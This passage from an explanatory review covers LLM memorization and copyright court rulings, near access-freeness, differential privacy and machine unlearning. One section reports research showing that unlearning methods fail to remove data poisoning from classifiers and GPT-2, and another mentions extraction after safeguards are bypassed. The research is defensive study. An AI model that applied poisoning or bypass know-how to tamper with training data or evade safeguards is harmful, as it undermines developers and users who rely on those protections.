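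One of Liu and colleagues' experiments also helps explain why failed extraction is weak evidence. Meta released two versions of Llama 3.1 405B, one from before the training that made it an assistant and one from after. The earlier version reproduced up to 2,680 words of a book in a row, which no summary could have supplied. Coverage was much lower in the assistant version, but fine-tuning restored most of it, so the assistant training had mostly hidden the text.

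Even a long match does not show where the developer got the text. Liu's team searched two large collections of web pages for their longest passages, ignoring case and punctuation. About 87% of the passages over 150 words appeared in at least one collection, so those could have come from the web. The team regards the other 13% as circumstantial evidence that developers trained on complete pirated books.

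### What courts have ruled

When Neel and Chang wrote their copyright chapter, they found no substantial court decision on language models. They report that most legal scholars considered training on protected works acceptable and expected legal trouble only if a model's output copied those works.

The scholars relied on fair use, a US defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors, but in AI cases they have focused mainly on whether the use is transformative, which means it gives the material a new purpose or meaning, and whether the use harms the market for the original.

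In June 2025, two federal judges in California accepted the fair use defence for training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

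In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the suit that Sarah Silverman had joined, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He thought AI output could harm authors by diluting the market for their books, and that such harm could defeat a fair use defence, but the plaintiffs had not proved it. Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of plaintiffs showed that the models could output substantial parts of their books. These rulings therefore support the scholars' view of training, but leave open how a judge would treat evidence like the Harry Potter results.

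A Munich court did have evidence of copying when it ruled in November 2025 for GEMA, a German music rights society, in a case against OpenAI over song lyrics. It found that both the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers and the lyrics memorized in the model's weights could be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Earlier in November 2025, the High Court in London had taken a different view of weights in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. It found no infringement because, in its view, the model did not store its training images.

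The first US appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win over Ross Intelligence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross, a defunct startup, had used material derived from Westlaw's case summaries to build a rival legal search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The ruling is a weak precedent for chatbots because Ross used the summaries to compete directly with their owner.

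Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan may soon issue a decision on chatbots in a combined case by the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by 11 November, when *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that he had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders.

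Part of that dispute is about how easily a model must reproduce a text for the reproduction to count. OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That figure comes from one side's expert and measures what users ordinarily receive, which can be very little even if the model stores a great deal. The law professor Matthew Sag, whom Neel and Chang cite in favour of training, argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that courts should judge outputs under realistic conditions. On that view, text that comes out only after someone bypasses the safeguards should count for little, and the Gemini and Grok results are harder to dismiss.

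Liu and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the Google Books case of 2015. The appeals court allowed Google to scan whole books partly because Google protected the scans well, and warned that exposing large parts of them could harm authors' sales. If judges apply this reasoning to language models, weak safeguards could hurt a developer's defence even when few users exploit them.

### Near access-freeness

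Neel and Chang doubt that the obvious technical fixes would satisfy copyright law. Removing every protected work from the training data could leave a model with little literature from after the 1920s. A filter that blocks exact copies lets through copies with small changes in format or wording.

They give more space to near access-freeness. In its strictest form, this criterion requires that for every protected work $C$, prompt $x$ and output $y$:

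$$p(y\mid x)\le 2^{k}\cdot \mathrm{safe}_C(y\mid x)$$

Here $\mathrm{safe}_C$ is a "safe" model that never had access to $C$, and the developer chooses the number of bits, $k$. With $k=10$, a passage can be at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely as under the safe model. If the safe model would write a certain paragraph with a probability of $10^{-40}$, the real model's limit is about $10^{-37}$, so it is extremely unlikely to produce it. The definition also permits coincidental matches and quotation on request, since the safe model would also comply if a user pasted in a page and asked for a copy.

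One way to build such a model is to train two safe models on separate halves of the data. If no protected work appears in both halves, at least one of the two has never seen it. The system draws an output from the main model and accepts it with this probability:

$$\min\left\{1,\ \min_{q}\frac{2^{k}\,q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\right\}$$

Here $q$ ranges over the two safe models. If the system rejects the output, it draws again. Suppose the main model gives a memorized passage a probability of 1 in 100 and one safe model gives it $10^{-12}$. With $k=10$, the system accepts the passage about once in every 10 million times it is drawn. The final guarantee is slightly weaker than $k$ bits, because rejecting some outputs makes the rest more likely. If the system rejects half of all draws, the limit rises from 10 to 11 bits.

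The inequality looks much like differential privacy, but Niva Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2023) give four reasons why copyright is different. Copyright allows some direct reuse, as in quotation, parody and research. It also expires, and it does not cover facts, ideas or methods. Finally, differential privacy allows a small chance of reproducing a training example exactly, while an exact copy of a protected work can be a legal problem however unlikely it was.

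Neel and Chang write that near access-freeness respects these differences, which seems too generous. If a fact appears in only one protected book, the safe model was not trained on it, so the criterion restricts the fact as strictly as the author's sentences. It makes a parody unlikely for the same reason. It also allows a small chance of an exact copy, as differential privacy does.

A more serious problem is that the limit applies to each response separately. Suppose a user asks for a novel a few words at a time. Given the text so far, the safe model might produce the next few words with a probability of 1 in 1,000. An allowance of 10 bits lets the real model produce them every time, and the user can repeat this to the end of the book. Aloni Cohen (2025) proved that models can satisfy near access-freeness and still enable verbatim copying. Cohen proposed a replacement that differential privacy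 guarantees, provided that no protected work influences more than one item in the training data. Harry Potter would fail that condition because people quote it all over the web.

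## Differential privacy and unlearning: what is proved and what is tested

A proof of differential privacy limits every possible attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure $A$ is differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $W$ of models that training could produce,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in W]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in W]+\delta$$

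In the strict version, $\delta$ is zero. Most practical methods need a small positive $\delta$, normally less than one divided by the number of records, so there is a tiny probability that the limit does not hold.

### How much an epsilon promises

Neel and Chang translate ε into a limit on membership inference. Whatever model comes out of training, it was at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely to come out with a given record as without it. Seeing the model can therefore multiply an attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, and an attacker who starts at even odds can end up no more certain than $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. The same inequality limits attackers who start with a weaker suspicion or have to keep false positives rare (these figures ignore $\delta$):

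| ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% | Most members an attack can catch at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 6.7 | 99.9% | 89% | 99.9% |

At ε = 6.7 the proof rules out almost no leakage, but that doesn't mean the model leaks. Measured leakage can be small even without a proof. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the model was trained without differential privacy, yet the basic attack identified 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, about half the rate that ε = 2 would allow. That figure is an average over ordinary documents under one attack, whereas a differential privacy guarantee covers the most exposed record, even against an attacker who knows all the others.

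### Clipping and noise

The standard method is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary training computes a gradient, the change in the weights that would reduce the loss fastest, and takes a small step in that direction. DP-SGD changes this as follows:

1. The training program draws a random batch of $L$ examples and computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for each.
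2. It clips the gradients, shrinking any that is longer than a chosen limit $C$ to length $C$.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random Gaussian noise, and divides by the batch size.
4. It updates the weights with the result and repeats.
5. An accounting program works out the total ε and $\delta$ for all the steps together.

Steps 2 and 3 amount to this formula, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise:

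$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\lVert g_i\rVert/C)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Clipping stops any single example from moving the gradient sum by more than $C$, so noise proportional to $C$ can hide whether that example was included. The noise added to the sum does not grow with the batch, so a batch ten times larger has a tenth as much noise in its average. Each extra step reveals a little more about the data, so a longer run needs more noise per step to stay within the same ε.

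The survey's main evidence on pre-training comes from Rohan Anil and colleagues (2021), who trained BERT-Large with differential privacy. Using batches of 2 million examples instead of a more typical 32,000, they reached 60% accuracy, compared with 70% without differential privacy.

Fine-tuning went better. Da Yu and colleagues (2022) took RoBERTa, a model pre-trained on public text, froze its weights, and used DP-SGD to train a small number of new ones. At ε = 6.7, their method averaged 90.3% on four language-understanding tasks, against 93.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Neel and Chang call this a modest drop, and it is, but at that ε the proof does not rule out near-certain membership inference. The evidence that such a model is private comes largely from experiments, in which the survey reports that attacks do much worse against differentially private models.

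### Private pre-training after the survey

Neel and Chang judged private pre-training "largely unsolved". In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues explained why it is hard. They trained BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels and fitted a function that predicts the loss from the amount of computation, data and privacy. For a fixed amount of computation, the best private model is typically at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one, because so much of the computation must go into large batches. Beyond a certain point, more computation barely improves the model unless the developer also finds more data or accepts a larger ε.

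Google then used an extended version of these laws to train a model with a billion parameters, described in *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025). At the time, it was the largest openly released model pre-trained entirely with differential privacy. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. Training took 100,000 steps, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly four passes through 13 trillion tokens in total.

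To test for memorization, the team prompted each model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original. They counted exact matches and those within 10% of the original by edit distance. They detected memorization in every ordinary Gemma model they tested, but none in VaultGemma. The test covered only verbatim and near-verbatim recall, so it does not show how well VaultGemma would resist membership inference, where the evidence comes from the proof.

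The price is clear from the test scores, given here in percent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Some of the gap to Gemma 3 comes from its newer training recipe, but Sinha and colleagues themselves estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Neel and Chang's conclusion was fair in 2024 and needs only a small correction: a developer can now pre-train a billion-parameter model with a meaningful ε, but the result is roughly as capable as GPT-2.

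### A sequence is not a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Two sequences that contain the same text count as two separate records, which matters because the team sampled some documents up to seven times.

The standard rule for groups of records multiplies ε by the size of the group. Two copies of a text therefore have a combined ε of 4, so an attacker who starts at even odds could reach up to 98% certainty. With seven copies, ε is 14 and the limit is above 99.999%. Someone whose name and address appear in a hundred sequences gets no useful guarantee. Repetition also increases memorization most, so the guarantee is weakest for the text most likely to be memorized. The actual leakage may be far below these limits, as the recall test suggests. McKenna and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that each person contributes a single sequence.

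A developer who knows which data belongs to which user can protect people instead, by clipping each user's whole contribution. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues did this in 2018 with a small next-word predictor trained on the posts of 763,430 Reddit users. Its accuracy fell only from 17.62% to 17.49% at an ε of about 4.6. But web text isn't labeled with everyone it concerns, and much of what it reveals about a person was written by someone else.

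### What counts as unlearning

A developer has to choose differential privacy before training, while unlearning handles deletion requests that arrive after training. Let $D$ be the training data, $D_f$ the part to delete, and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if $U$ produces each possible model with the same probability as retraining on the remaining data, $D\setminus D_f$. It is approximate if the two sets of probabilities differ by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and an additive $\delta$, in both directions.

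The approximate definition of unlearning resembles differential privacy. A differentially private model is already close to one trained without any single record, so the developer can satisfy the definition for one deleted record without changing the model. This guarantee weakens as more records are deleted, just as it does when text is repeated in the training data.

The best-known exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), from Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2020). The developer splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, adding the shard's data slice by slice and saving the weights before each new slice. The developer then combines the models' predictions by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model for that record's shard, starting from the weights saved before the record's slice was added. This was 4.63 and 2.45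 times as fast as full retraining on two simple tasks, but only 1.36 times as fast on ImageNet, a large image collection. Each model also learns from only a fraction of the data, which is a serious drawback for language models. Kumar and colleagues (2022) made retraining about 100 times faster for BERT by training small add-on modules instead of all the weights, which lowered task scores by 1–6%.

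People may also ask to have their data deleted because of what the model has revealed about them, but standard proofs assume that they don't. Varun Gupta, Neel and colleagues (2021) showed how to extend a guarantee to such requests if the developer reveals the procedure's random choices only in a differentially private way.

### Neel's proof and its conditions

*Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoids retraining altogether. After a deletion, the developer starts from the current weights, takes a few steps of gradient descent on the remaining data, and adds Gaussian noise before publishing the model.

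To see why this works, suppose the model is just the average of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Deleting one number moves the average by at most about 0.001, so a few steps of gradient descent bring the old average very near the new one, and noise several times larger than 0.001 hides the remaining difference. The proof generalizes this to strongly convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. For these losses, one deletion moves the lowest point only slightly, and each step of gradient descent closes a fixed share of the distance to it.

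The proof does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex. Neel and Chang call the result "provably indistinguishable" from retraining but do not mention the convexity condition. This omission is surprising because their survey is about language models and Neel is the method's first author. If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the proof also requires the developer to keep a secret copy of the weights without the noise. Neel and colleagues acknowledge that users must then trust the developer to keep that copy secure.

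### Methods without a proof

For unlearning in language models, researchers have mostly relied on heuristics. Joel Jang and colleagues, for example, applied gradient ascent to GPT-Neo and OPT models, training them to become worse at predicting the text to be deleted. The models' scores on nine other tasks barely changed when the researchers deleted a few passages, but fell when they deleted 128 at once.

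It is hard to know when to stop unlearning a passage. A model that never saw the passage would still predict it to some degree, and the developer does not know how well. Stopping too early or too late leaves a trace, because the model then predicts the passage better or worse than if it had never seen it.

In-context unlearning, by Martin Pawelczyk, Neel and Himabindu Lakkaraju, does not change the model's weights. To forget a film review labelled positive, for example, the developer puts it at the start of every prompt with the label "negative", followed by a few correctly labelled reviews. On two Bloom models of up to 1.1 billion parameters, this brought the AUC of a LiRA attack close to 0.5. The method is useful to someone who can access a model only through its prompts, but it is poorly suited to erasure requests because the developer has to keep the record to continue using it in prompts.

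### Harry Potter and stricter audits

Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich (2023) tried to remove the Harry Potter series from Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama model. To find words peculiar to the series, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which words it predicted more strongly than before. They replaced those words with generic ones and fine-tuned the original model on the altered text. When asked to name Harry's two best friends, the fine-tuned model named "a talking cat and a dragon".

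Weijia Shi and colleagues soon found remnants of the books in the model. They used Min-K% to pick out passages that the model seemed to have retained, and when they prompted it with those passages, it produced content from the books. Min-K% alone would be weak evidence, but the model's output confirmed the result.

Neel and Chang reply that withstanding a determined adversary is "perhaps too high of a standard" for a large body of text, and that performance on average prompts might be a better test. The average-prompt test is reasonable if the aim is to stop ordinary users from coming across the text, but it would be wrong for medical records, where the concern is a determined adversary.

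Neither side compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the novels, which is also the comparison that defines unlearning. The retrained model would still have seen reviews, fan pages and quotations, and could probably name Ron and Hermione. Remnants alone therefore don't prove that unlearning failed, and a model that answers with the talking cat has lost more than retraining would have removed.

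Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2024) did compare an unlearned model with a retrained one. Audits had usually applied one attack to all the deleted records, which misses differences that are large for some records and small for others. Hayes's team instead fitted a version of LiRA to each record and tested it on Google's PaLM 2, fine-tuned on a small dataset and then unlearned with standard gradient-based methods. The attack distinguished the unlearned model from a retrained one over 80% of the time. The survey reports this result and the warning that weaker audits create a false sense of security, which is hard to reconcile with its lenient treatment of the Harry Potter study.

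### Poison as a test

Neel's later work is more critical of unlearning than the survey. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di, Neel and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on poisoned data, meaning data that someone had tampered with. They trained an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 on partly poisoned data, then gave each method the exact list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training. A successful method should leave a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the poisoned examples.

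One of the poisons makes a particularly sensitive test. The researchers added random noise $\xi$, with standard deviation $s$, to some training examples and kept a record of it. For each example, they then computed

$$I=\frac{\langle g,\xi\rangle}{s\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the clean example. If the model retains no trace of the noise, $I$ averages zero, and a positive average means that some influence remains. The test needs only one training run, while a LiRA-style audit can need hundreds of models. Most of the eight methods looked successful under a standard membership inference test, but this one showed that none had fully removed the poison.

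The word "fails" in the title overstates some of the results. In one attack, 1,250 poisoned images lowered the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continuing to train on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the retrained model's 89.2%, while gradient ascent reduced it to random guessing. But continued training typically failed against targeted poisons, and methods that helped the image classifier often did nothing for GPT-2. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods for image classifiers, also found that success varied greatly with the type of attack.

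Attackers design poison to have an outsized effect, so a method might fail on poison and still work for an ordinary person's record. Pawelczyk and colleagues found some support for this in simple models, where poison shifts the weights further than ordinary examples do, and in directions that training on clean data hardly corrects. This concern applies less to the noise poison, which has almost no effect on performance but still leaves a trace. A position paper, *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026), values poisoning tests because poison changes a model's behaviour, so the model cannot pass merely by declining to repeat a passage.

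### Predicting the retrained model

Gradient ascent has no target to aim for, and Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, a paper Neel also worked on, try to supply one. They estimate how much each training example $i$ contributes to the model's output on an input $x$, and call this $\beta_i(x)$. Subtracting the contributions of the deleted examples from the current output predicts what a retrained model would give:

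$$h(x)=f_x(\theta)-\sum_{i\in D_f}\beta_i(x)$$

They then fine-tune the model to match these predictions on the deleted examples and on a sample of the rest. Given the true outputs of retrained image classifiers, this fine-tuning came close to full retraining with less than 5% of the computation. Partial retraining needed over 60% to do as well on the deleted examples. The predicted outputs worked nearly as well as the true ones. Several earlier methods did worse than leaving the model unchanged.

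The saving excludes the computation needed to estimate the contributions, which took between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained models. Georgiev and colleagues treat this as a one-time computation spread over later deletions. That makes sense for small image classifiers, but a developer who cannot afford to retrain a language model even once could not produce these estimates. An estimate that used a thousandth of the computation led to worse unlearning.

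### Removing data and suppressing outputs

Even perfect unlearning might not do what people want. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which Neel co-wrote, distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing unwanted outputs. Retraining without the data removes its influence, but the new model may still produce similar content from what remains. For example, it could infer something sensitive about a person's health from the records of similar people and a few details in the prompt. An image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse can still learn to draw the character from people's personal photographs.

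Suppression, by contrast, leaves the information in the system. A filter can block pictures of Spiderman only if some part of the system can recognize Spiderman. Most of what researchers call unlearning in language models is suppression in this sense, including the Harry Potter experiment. Bogen and colleagues think suppression may be enough where the law regulates a model's outputs, but probably not where it requires the developer to remove the data itself. Methods like SISA could meet that stricter requirement, but developers must use them from the start and cannot apply them to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B.
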